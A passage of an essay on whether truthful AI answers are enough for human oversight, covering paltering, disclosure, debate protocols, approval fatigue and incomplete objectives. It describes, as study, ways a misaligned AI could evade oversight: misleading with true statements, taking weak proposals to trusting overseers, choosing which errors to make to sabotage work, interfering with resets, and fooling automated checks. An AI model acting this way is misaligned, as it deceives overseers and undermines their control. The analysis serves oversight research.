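| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering worked about as well as lying, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The three groups of sellers trusted their buyers about equally until the researchers revealed the buyers' plans. Afterwards, sellers rated their buyers' honesty on a scale from 1 to 7, giving truthful buyers an average of 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3.

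People also seem to palter more readily than they lie. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked if it had ever had problems. One group could admit the problems or deny them. The other could admit them or reply that the car drove smoothly and had recently started in freezing weather. Although lying gave people an 80% chance of a $1 bonus and paltering only a 60% chance, 71% of the second group paltered, while 55% of the first group lied. Participants also rated paltering as more ethical than lying. An AI might learn to palter for a different reason, since training that penalised only false statements would not penalise paltering.

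A Harvard investigation found one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, responsible for research misconduct in other work, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project traces who collected the data for her joint papers. According to its *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she had no part in collecting the data for either experiment, and the fourth doesn't know. The land experiment was also small, with fewer than 30 sellers in each group.

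*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways language models deceive people. It lists this behaviour as "pragmatic distortion", alongside fabrication and omission.

A resident who questions a truthful AI has one big advantage over the sellers, whose buyer could have lied if they had pressed him. The resident can insist on a yes or a no, and the AI must then tell the truth or refuse to answer. *Truthful AI* calls this questioning *truthfulness amplification*. A user could ask "Is that everything you know about the topic?" or whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. *Truthful AI* also describes a hypothetical firm of auditors with a public record of judging what is misleading. Users could ask the AI whether those auditors would say it had misled them in the last three minutes. Truthfulness amplification requires an AI that can and will answer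 such questions, and people who distrust any AI that can't or won't.

### What silence gives away

That last condition depends on people treating a refusal as bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) both showed that, in the right conditions, treating a refusal this way is enough to bring out all the facts.

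Suppose a firm offers the town a levee that has a 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% chance of failing each year, and the town thinks all five figures are equally likely. The firm knows the figure and can either prove it or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If firms always kept quiet, the town would assume the average, 3%, so a firm whose levee had a risk of 1% or 2% would rather prove it. Once those firms speak up, the town knows that a quiet firm's levee has a risk of 3%, 4% or 5%, and the average rises to 4%. Now a firm at 3% wants to speak up too, which raises the average for quiet firms to 4.5%, so a firm at 4% also speaks up. Only a firm at 5% has no reason to speak, so the town can infer from a firm's silence that its levee has a 5% risk.

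According to Hagenbach and Saucet, this result assumes that listeners want to learn the truth, know what the speaker is trying to achieve, and draw the right conclusions from what the speaker leaves out.

Listeners must also know that the speaker has the information. Suppose half of all firms have never tested their levees and can't prove that they haven't. Firms with a risk of 1%, 2% or 3% still disclose it, but the silent firms now include many that don't know their risk. The average risk among silent firms is then about 3.4%, so the firm whose levee has a 5% risk can look safer than it is by staying silent. A truthful AI is easier to deal with than a firm because the town can ask whether it knows the risk, and it can't falsely say no.

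But the town knows that the firm wants to sell a levee, whereas an overseer may have no idea what a misaligned AI wants. If the AI won't discuss the side effects of plan B, it may be hiding a harm because it wants the town to choose B, or hiding a benefit because it wants the town to choose A. The town could reject any plan if the AI leaves a question about it unanswered, but then an AI that disliked plan B could get it rejected by not answering. This hardly matters for the modest claim, provided that rejecting a plan is safe, but it matters a lot for the strong claim, since the rejected plan may be the one the town would have liked best.

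The result also depends on the listener being suspicious, and listeners vary in how suspicious they are. Rappoport (2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants jurors with the least sceptical beliefs about his evidence. An AI that worked with many overseers might learn to take its weakest proposals to the most trusting one.

Another reply is to consult rivals. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between informants brings out the truth. If the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener needs much less skill and much less knowledge of their aims, because one informant will want to reveal whatever the other wants to hide. If an AI arguing for plan B didn't mention the homes, an AI arguing for plan A would. The debate proposal relies on the same mechanism.

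The condition about opposed interests matters because competitors can share an interest in leaving something out. Two builders competing for the contract will expose the faults in each other's plans, but neither has any reason to point out that the town could move the riverside district uphill and build nothing. Two AIs that both stood to gain from controlling the town's pumps might argue about which plan was better and never mention that both plans handed over the controls. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough if the listener is naive or poorly informed and the informants' interests do not meet this condition.

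### Misleading about what?

Requiring the AI never to mislead anyone is not a workable remedy for paltering. No speaker could obey that rule, because every statement misleads somebody about something.

Suppose the AI tells the residents that plan B would demolish 300 homes. They know that most plans of that kind also close the old bridge, so they become more confident that it will close, when in fact it will stay open. They have reasonably drawn a false conclusion from a true and relevant statement. If the AI adds that the bridge will stay open, some of them will wrongly assume that the bus will still cross it. Each correction changes many other beliefs, some of them for the worse. Since the AI has to stop somewhere, it makes sense to stop when the remaining false beliefs don't matter to the residents.

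*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets out rules for deciding whether an AI's answer is deceptive. Withholding information counts as deceptive only if the evidence supports the conclusion that the AI was trying to create or preserve a "materially false impression", and an AI may leave out irrelevant details. Anyone applying these rules has to know what is material and what is irrelevant, which depends on what the reader cares about.

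This is a serious problem for the claim that the AI doesn't need to know anything about people's values. To decide what to mention, it has to know that the residents care about homes, and roughly how much they care about smaller things. If they count each home as 0.05, plan B is ahead by 7. The AI can then safely leave out an effect of plan B that the residents would count as a loss of 0.5, but not one they would count as a loss of 8, or twenty effects of 0.5 each.

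Still, the AI can know what goes into the comparison without knowing the exact weights. A language model trained on much of what people have written surely knows that they mind losing their homes. So the argument can still hold with a weaker claim, that the AI must know roughly what people value but need not share those values. But the same knowledge would help an AI mislead people with true statements, because it would know which omissions mattered most. An overseer would therefore need a reason to think that the AI was using its knowledge of people's values to inform them.

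### Whether "safe" is a fact

A truthful answer can also contain a value judgment. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make one whenever they accept a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

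Suppose the AI has to call each flood plan either "safe" or "unsafe". The residents count a flood as a loss of 400, and suppose that a false alarm would cost them 10. If *p* is the probability of a flood, the AI should say "safe" when

400*p* < 10(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is below about 2.4%. Plan B, with its 2% risk, is safe, and plan A, with its 5% risk, is not. But if the residents counted a flood as 1,000, the limit would be about 1%, and neither plan would be safe. The river and the engineering are the same in both cases. An AI that says "safe" has therefore used a number that it was supposed to leave to the residents.

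Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One hypothesis can matter to many different decisions, and a mistake that is trivial in one may be terrible in another, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. If an AI follows Jeffrey's advice and reports a 2% chance of flooding, one town can use that figure to decide whether to build a car park by the river, and another can use it to decide whether to build a hospital there.

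Jeffrey advised scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports it. Jeffrey answered that being 2% confident of a flood is different from accepting a theory about how confident to be. Jeffrey seems right, and his advice suits an AI that produces probabilities directly. But part of Rudner's point remains, because somebody has to decide how long the AI should calculate before it reports a figure, and it makes sense to spend longer on a dam than on a garden pond.

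Jeffrey's advice also works only if the event has a clear description. "The river rises above the top of the levee" is clear, but "plan B causes harm" isn't, because calling something harm both describes it and judges it to be bad. Suppose that one flood in 20 would kill somebody. The probability of harm under plan B is then 0.1% if harm means a death in a flood, 2% if it means any flood, and close to 100% if it means that somebody loses their home to the plan. All three probabilities could be accurate, but whoever defines harm makes a value judgment, as designers do when they choose the harmful event for a guardrail. The AI can avoid making that judgment if people ask about floods, deaths and demolitions separately, but then they have to decide which events to ask about.

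### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far, the AI has described a world that its answers don't change. But some forecasts affect the event they predict, and then there may be more than one true answer.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in $1. It keeps $20 in cash and has lent out the other $80, but it would get only $40 for those loans if it had to sell them in a hurry. In an ordinary week, ten people withdraw their money and the bank pays them easily. If everyone withdrew at once, the bank could raise only $60 of the $100 it owes, and it would fail.

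Suppose somebody asks an AI that everyone trusts whether the bank will fail this week. If the AI announces that it will, all 100 depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the AI announces that the bank will survive, only the usual ten withdraw and it survives. Either forecast comes true once announced, so requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't determine which one it should give.

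The same problem can be put in terms of probabilities. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that the bank fails if the AI announces a probability of *p*. The announcement is accurate if

*f*(*p*) = *p*

and in this case both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. If the AI picks the forecast with the better result, it is acting on a view about which result is better. If it has no such view, like the disinterested predictor in the Scientist AI proposal, it will still give one answer or the other, and some accident of its training may decide whether the bank survives.

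Some forecasts can make themselves false. If an AI announces that the coast road will be jammed, drivers may stay away, leaving it empty. If it announces that the road will be clear, they may all set out and jam it. If drivers react this way, neither a plain "yes" nor a plain "no" to whether the road will be jammed would be true.

One solution is to ask the AI what would happen after each possible announcement. If it tells a central bank privately that a forecast of failure would cause a run and a forecast of survival would not, the central bank, rather than the AI, can choose which one to publish. This works less well if depositors hear both forecasts, because what each of them does then depends on what they expect the others to do. Another solution is to ask what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. That question has a definite answer, but the answer may stop being accurate once somebody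 publishes it.

### Whether anyone can get such answers

All of this assumes that developers can train an AI to be honest. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. In their example, an AI learns to check computer code from an engineer's judgments, and nobody can tell whether it is predicting the engineer's verdict or the code's correctness until it meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem also applies to systems without goals of their own, including Scientist AI. It assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address questions about things for which the AI has no matching concept.

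Some researchers hope to avoid the engineer's mistakes by using no human judgments, or only judgments on easy questions. Researchers taking the first approach, *unsupervised elicitation*, might look for a pattern inside the model that consistently separates statements from their opposites, and hope that the pattern is truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods in conditions closer to real use.

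In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, given a prompt in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In another, the methods had to learn to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when 99% or all of the training examples were safe. A third test mixed maths with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, to see whether the methods would give the opinions a middling score instead of classifying them as true or false.

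No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent in the model, such as a statement's political leaning, even when the prompt was about the statement's accuracy. Combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used Llama 3.1, an older and fairly small family of models, and didn't let the models reason before answering, so newer systems might do better.

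A resident who hears "2%" also needs to know whether the AI calculated that number or made it up. *Truthful AI* suggests that evaluators test an AI for *calibration*, meaning that statements it calls 2% likely turn out to be true about 2% of the time. Evaluators can check this on questions with known answers, but the outcome of a flood plan isn't known in advance.

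## How much a person can check

The second premise is that people can take in enough of the answers. In the flood example, the AI reported five numbers about two plans, which anyone could read in a minute. But an AI that ran a town's pumps, paid its bills and wrote its software might make a million decisions a year.

Suppose the AI gives a truthful account of what each decision led to, and a resident picks 300 accounts at random and reads them. None of the 300 decisions was bad. If a fraction *p* of the million were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about

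(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The resident can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the decisions were bad. But 1% of a million is 10,000.

Reading more accounts improves the odds slowly. If only ten of the million decisions were bad, the resident would have to read about 259,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At five minutes each, that is almost eleven years of full-time work. If only one decision was bad, the resident would have to read 950,000 accounts for the same chance of finding it.

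Software such as a guardrail can check every decision and block the ones that are too risky, but small risks add up. If a guardrail lets through a thousand actions that each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

and the expected number of harms is five. To keep the chance of any harm in a thousand actions down to 1%, the designers would need a threshold of about 1 in 100,000.

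The risks might not be independent. If all thousand actions depended on the same dam, the chance of any harm could be as low as 0.5%, but if the dam failed, all thousand would cause harm at once. Designers who don't know how the risks are related could instead set a budget for the sum of the separate chances, because the chance of at least one harm is never more than that sum. With a budget of 1%, though, the software would have to stop after two actions, and the town would lose any benefit from the other 998.

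The sampling calculation leaves out the main advantage of a truthful AI, which is that people can ask it where the problems are instead of reading random samples. The resident could ask, "Would any of these million decisions put somebody's life at risk?" and get a single answer that covers all of them. This is a good defense of the modest claim but a weaker defense of the strong claim. To answer "Which of these decisions would I object to?", the AI would need to know the resident's values in some detail, and a truthful list might have 10,000 entries.

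### Information that people don't use

Governments have tried for decades to improve people's choices by making better-informed parties tell them the truth. Lenders must state their interest rates, doctors must describe the risks of surgery, and websites must show their terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that these requirements regularly fail to improve people's decisions.

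Most people don't read what they receive. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found that about 1 in 1,000 people scrolled through the terms of an online agreement before accepting it. Those who did typically spent 29 seconds on terms that averaged more than 2,000 words. The website PC Pitstop hid an offer of $1,000 in a software licence, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

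People struggle to understand even information that matters to them. Fagerlin and colleagues found that fewer than half of the breast-cancer patients they studied understood survival rates, and fewer than a fifth understood recurrence rates, although the patients thought both were important. Hall and colleagues tried to teach people how insurers paid their doctors. They mailed the information, then telephoned to quiz people and repeat what they had missed. Most people still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

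Even useful information can be more than a person has time to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem, and illustrate it with an imaginary man who reads every disclosure he comes across, from the sticker on his toaster to the terms of his newspaper's website. The reading takes up much of his day and improves none of his decisions. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies of the websites they use would take American consumers time worth $652 billion a year.

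Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) go too far when they conclude, in *More than you wanted to know*, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". According to a reply in The Regulatory Review, they ignored many cases where disclosure seems to work. Loewenstein and colleagues describe some such cases. When Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades, customers changed where they ate and restaurants became cleaner. Calorie labels seem to have had little effect on what most customers ordered, but fast-food chains in places that required the labels added healthier main dishes. An AI's developers might also behave better if they knew that anyone could ask about the consequences of its actions, even if few people did.

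The evidence also concerns standard documents, and an AI can do better than those by answering a person's specific questions. Chris reads a two-page form about his flu shot, but it doesn't mention his one worry, a rumour that some versions are unsafe. If he had asked a truthful AI about the rumour, it could have answered in two lines.

A hygiene grade works partly because it is short, but a short summary leaves things out, and the people being graded may improve only what the summary covers. Dranove and colleagues found that when the authorities published report cards on health-care providers, providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients. An AI that learned to produce plans with good summaries might also improve only what the summaries covered, even if every summary was true.

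### What people approve

More direct evidence comes from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Its maker, Anthropic, noticed that users stopped paying attention to the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To test how careful people are, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. An automated check judged the same commands.

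| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding a human to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands.

This makes the sampling problem worse. If the resident who read 300 accounts would have noticed only 13.6% of the bad decisions in them, finding none would rule out only a rate of bad decisions above about 7.3%, so as many as about 73,000 of the million decisions could be bad.

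Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't protecting projects of their own. The requests also showed people a command rather than its consequences. More of them might have stopped if they had read "This will delete your customers' records." Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, but the users were evidently paying attention. People seem to make better use of a few important choices in plain language than of hundreds of small ones, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.

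### Plans that nobody can follow

A single decision can also be too much to check. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody understands. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them.

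Truthful answers about consequences resolve much of this dilemma. People don't need to follow the physics if they can ask whether the accelerator would work, what it would cost and whether it would hurt anyone. A page of answers may be enough, because people want an accelerator for a fairly narrow purpose.

Checking is harder if the AI proposes to reorganise a country's health service, because the plan would affect millions of patients and nobody could read about them all. The AI could truthfully report that the average wait would fall from ten weeks to eight, even if one patient in twenty would wait thirty weeks. People can ask about the longest waits, but each new question adds to what they have to read, and eventually they have to trust a summary or refuse the plan. If they refuse, the modest claim usually still holds, but the strong claim fails if they would have liked the plan.

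### A model that judges in people's place

People could delegate the judging as well as the predicting. In the vault example and in the plan for training agents in *Truthful AI*, a model learns from a sample of people's judgments. A model can read a million accounts, far more than a person could.

But the model may be wrong about cases unlike the ones it learned from. Suppose the residents of the river town judge hundreds of flood plans that would each demolish a few scattered homes, and they count each home as a loss of 0.05. The model learns to multiply the number of homes by 0.05. Plan B would demolish 300 homes in one district, so the model counts this as a loss of 15. That gives plan B a total loss of 33, and the model chooses it over plan A, which has a total loss of 40. The residents would have added another 15 for the loss of the district itself, bringing plan B to 48, so they would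 have chosen plan A if they had looked. Everything they were told was true, but the model had learned the wrong value from their examples.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a harder version of this problem, in which AI agents do alignment research that people can't reliably judge. Training the agents directly on human approval isn't enough, because people may approve of work that is wrong. Developers could train them on easier tasks instead, but they couldn't directly check the results on the hard tasks, so they would have to predict how well the training carried over. The residents are better off in one respect, because they can judge any particular flood plan if they take the time, though they can't judge all of them.

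The model's errors also matter more if an AI searches for plans that the model rates highly. Suppose the model is right about 99.99% of plans but gives top marks to the other 0.01%, which are terrible. If the AI considers 100,000 plans, about ten terrible ones get top marks, and a search for the highest score may well pick one of them. Evaluators therefore have to test such a model on cases designed to fool it. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the automated check in Claude Code this way, the check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

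Debate needs learned judges too, because people can't decide every debate in a long training run. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model simulates the human judges, so a developer would have to show that the humans make no large systematic errors and that the model imitates them well. Random mistakes should average out during training, but if judges always fall for the same trick, the debaters will learn to use it. The model might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose to help the AI being trained.

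### Reading one line of argument

Debate can save a judge a lot of reading, as it did when two AIs disagreed about how many primes there are below a billion. If each claim about a plan rested on ten smaller claims, and each of those on ten more, six steps would lead to a million claims. But the debaters would follow only one claim at each step, and the judge would have to settle only the last one.

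*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one function gives the wrong result. They trace through the function until they disagree about a single step, which uses code from a shared library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can then check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

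This works if the honest debater can find the flaw. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest AI claims that the number is itself prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these ten claims must be false. Both AIs can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. The honest AI has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest AI then divides that range into ten, and the honest AI has to guess again. After six rounds, the honest AI has only a one in a million chance of having guessed right every time.

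A judge could also run the quick test and would soon catch this lie. The danger is greater in subjects where an AI knows something from long experience and has no short proof of it. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had come up naturally in debate experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the game so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The players are a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob.

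1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice earns more if his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then supports her answer with a few smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the original answer, Alice gains if she named the direction of his error correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
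4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that claim.
5. At the end, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

In the example about primes, Bob can say that the large number is almost certainly not prime, and that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent, because he expects exactly one of the ten claims to be false. Alice now has to find a mistake in his estimates. If she picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

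0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She can't profit from the false claim unless she knows where it is.

For any strategy Alice uses, Bob provably has a strategy that limits her average reward when she lies and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. The bound on the computing power Bob needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim Alice may make at one step, so she has to break arguments into a few pieces at a time.

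An honest Alice faces a different problem. Bob might lower his estimates of many true claims slightly, and the small errors could together make a true conclusion look false. The authors therefore require her argument to be *stable*. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if the chance that this changes the conclusion is always at most

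ρ × ε

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The claim that most studies favour the drug therefore has a ρ of 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study gives at most a 20% chance that the claim is wrong. A proof that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a ρ of 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could produce a 50% chance of failure. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake.

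Stability also affects the cost of training. With five levels of argument, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ⁵, which is 1,024 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. (The real numbers would also depend on constants that this leaves out.)

The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice know whether each smaller claim she uses is true, that training bring both players close to their best play, and that the human judgments at the end be right. Even then, the theorem proves only that Alice will answer most questions correctly, not that the judge will catch every lie.

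Alice loses if she has no stable argument, even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and it suits the modest claim. But a town might want a flood plan that works only if ten separate things go right, and this kind of debate could reject the plan even if all ten would go right.

Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could also exploit a judge who sees only one path by using a word in different senses in different parts of its argument. For example, "homes" might mean buildings when the debater says how many the town would lose, and households when it says how many the plan would protect. Each claim could be true by itself, and a judge who saw only one of them wouldn't notice the change in meaning.

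### Errors at random and errors by choice

The main argument assumes an AI that always tells the truth, but debate would at best produce one that is right most of the time. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If an AI that sets the town's traffic lights makes a few bad choices, some drivers wait longer and the developers correct it.

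When a few decisions can do serious damage, it also matters which ones go wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, and that sabotaging a project would take ten particular errors. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of making all ten of those errors is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But if the AI can choose its errors, it can make those ten and get the other 990 right. Its error rate is still 1%, and an overseer who read a random sample couldn't tell the two cases apart.

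UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced AI that controls when it fails. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume in their safety case that every error does as much damage as possible. In their example of an AI that does research in an offline datacentre, the developer has to show that sabotage would take more errors than the AI can make before the next reset. The resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across sessions, but they might not if the AI interfered with them or if copies of the same system coordinated without communicating.

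The developers also have another version of the AI check the final research paper, and they use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, all three debates in a set of three would miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three had the same blind spot, the chance of missing the flaw would still be 10%.

Repeated checks are also one of the few ideas for handling high-stakes decisions, where developers can't wait for a mistake and then retrain. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many possible actions and checking them before the AI carries one out. UK AISI suggests averaging over many answers so that no single answer decides the outcome. Neither group presents its suggestion as a full solution.

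### Which decisions are too much to check

The limit on what people can check matters little when they choose between a few plans whose important consequences fit on a page. It also matters little when an AI makes many small, reversible decisions, because people can read a sample of them and retrain the AI if the results are poor.

The limit on how much a person can check is serious when there are many decisions and any one of them could be a disaster. A random sample will probably miss the bad one, and a model that judges in people's place might miss it too. Truthful answers are most useful here, since one question about a clear danger can cover every decision at once. They help much less with decisions that are harmless but not what people would have chosen, because there may be thousands of these and no single question that identifies them.

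Small decisions can also add up to a large one. Suppose the river town allows 2,000 new buildings on the flood plain over several decades, and each raises the height of the next flood by half a millimetre. An AI could truthfully tell the residents this about each building, and they could reasonably approve every one. Together, the buildings would raise the flood by a metre, but the residents would find this out in time only if somebody asked about the combined effect.

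## Consequences nobody thinks to ask about

The argument's third premise is that people ask about everything they would care about. An *unasked consequence* is an effect the overseer would care about but does not think to ask about. For example, the residents who approved 2,000 buildings one at a time were in danger because nobody had asked about the total. Unlike a palterer, the AI need not be trying to mislead anyone.

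If nobody in the river town asks about homes, plan B looks much better than plan A. Residents who count each home as 0.05 would choose plan B anyway, but those who count each home as 0.1 end up with the wrong plan. If each resident had misread a number at random, the mistakes would tend to cancel out in a vote. This mistake doesn't, because hardly anybody wants to see homes demolished, so leaving them out makes plan B look better to nearly everyone.

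### Forgotten, inconceivable and tiny effects

The homes are an effect that the residents could have named but forgot, like the passport in the debate about where to go on vacation. People recognise a forgotten effect as soon as somebody mentions it, so a checklist or a rival AI may be enough to remind them.

Some effects are harder to ask about because people have no concept for them. A town choosing a source of drinking water in 1750 could not have asked about bacteria, but it could have asked whether the water would make anybody ill, and a truthful adviser who knew about bacteria would have said yes. People can ask about a result they have a word for without understanding its cause. Asking is harder when the result is also new, such as a change to human minds that nobody has experienced or described.

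Other effects are too small to mention one by one. Suppose a new road layout adds 20 seconds a day to the travel time of each of 10,000 residents. No sensible answer to "How would this affect me?" would include 20 seconds, but together the residents lose about 20,000 hours a year. They could ask the AI for the combined effect of everything it left out. But if that includes noise, litter and a worse view as well as lost time, the AI can't add them up without knowing how much of one the residents would trade for another.

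### Why an AI can't list everything

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, displaying information and plans for people to use or ignore. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that this is much easier to say in English than to build. An engineer would have to turn "describe the consequences" into something closer to "make the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences match reality", and then work out how a program could tell which consequences are relevant.

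In the same exchange, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one that destroys her music collection and one that leaves it intact. An AI that doesn't know music is valuable has no reason to mention the difference. It might also offer to free up a large amount of computer storage without mentioning that it would overwrite everyone's music to do so. Requiring it to report all changes to files would fix that case, but then it would presumably have to report changes to its own internal files too. Every action has a huge number of effects, and nobody could listen to a full list of them.

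His general point was that a description shouldn't lump together two outcomes that people value very differently. "Your grandmother is safe" covers both plans, so it fails this test. To make the test more exact, suppose an overseer reads a description of each plan and gives it a value within ε of the one she would give if she knew everything. The plan she picks can then be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because at worst her choice looks ε better than it is and the best plan looks ε worse.

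If the homes are left out, a resident who counts each home as 0.1 is wrong about plan B by 30, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 60, though the real loss is 8. A limit that loose is useless for choosing between plans A and B, but it still rules out plan C, which has a total of 401. Rough descriptions can therefore support the modest claim even when they are too rough to support the strong one.

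Language models resolve part of Yudkowsky's objection. A model can easily predict that a grandmother might miss her music, and developers could use it to choose which effects to report. The burning house no longer looks like a hard case. A tax reform is harder because it would have thousands of effects on people who disagree about which ones matter.

### What search does to an omission

So far, the omission has been a fixed error in the description of one plan. The error gets worse if an AI searches for plans that do well on the questions people ask.

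Suppose the AI keeps searching after it finds plan B, and discovers a plan that clears 600 homes instead of 300 to make room for a wider channel. The loss from this plan appears to be only 12, compared with 18 for plan B. A resident who counts each home as 0.1 would really lose 72. Nobody has asked about the homes, so the search counts clearing them as no loss.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people care about a set of attributes of the world and want more of each, but the AI's objective mentions only some of them. Because resources are limited, past a certain point increasing one attribute means reducing another. The AI gradually changes the world to maximize its objective.

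A town might have 12 units of money to divide among levees (*a*), roads (*b*) and a library (*c*). Suppose the residents' utility is

ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 12

but they only ever ask about levees and roads. The AI truthfully reports on both, and each year the residents pick the budget with the best answers.

| Levees | Roads | Library | Score on what they ask about | Their real utility |
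|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

At first the residents do well, since the library had more than its share and the levees needed the money. They are best off when each service gets 4 units, so anyone who judged the AI by its results up to that point would trust it. After that, each further improvement in the answers makes the residents worse off, and once the library has less than about 1.07 units, they are worse off than under the original budget.

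The first theorem in the paper is that if the process reaches a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If the library still had any money, moving a little of it to the roads would improve the score, so the process could not have finished.

That isn't always bad. If a law guaranteed the library at least 4 units, the process would stop at the best budget, even though nobody had asked about the library. The second theorem says when the outcome must be bad. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes people below *u* if two conditions hold:

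1. The possible states with a utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, because each extra unit spent on roads does less good than the last, while each extra unit taken from the library does more harm.

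Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers might tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. In the model, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four attributes.

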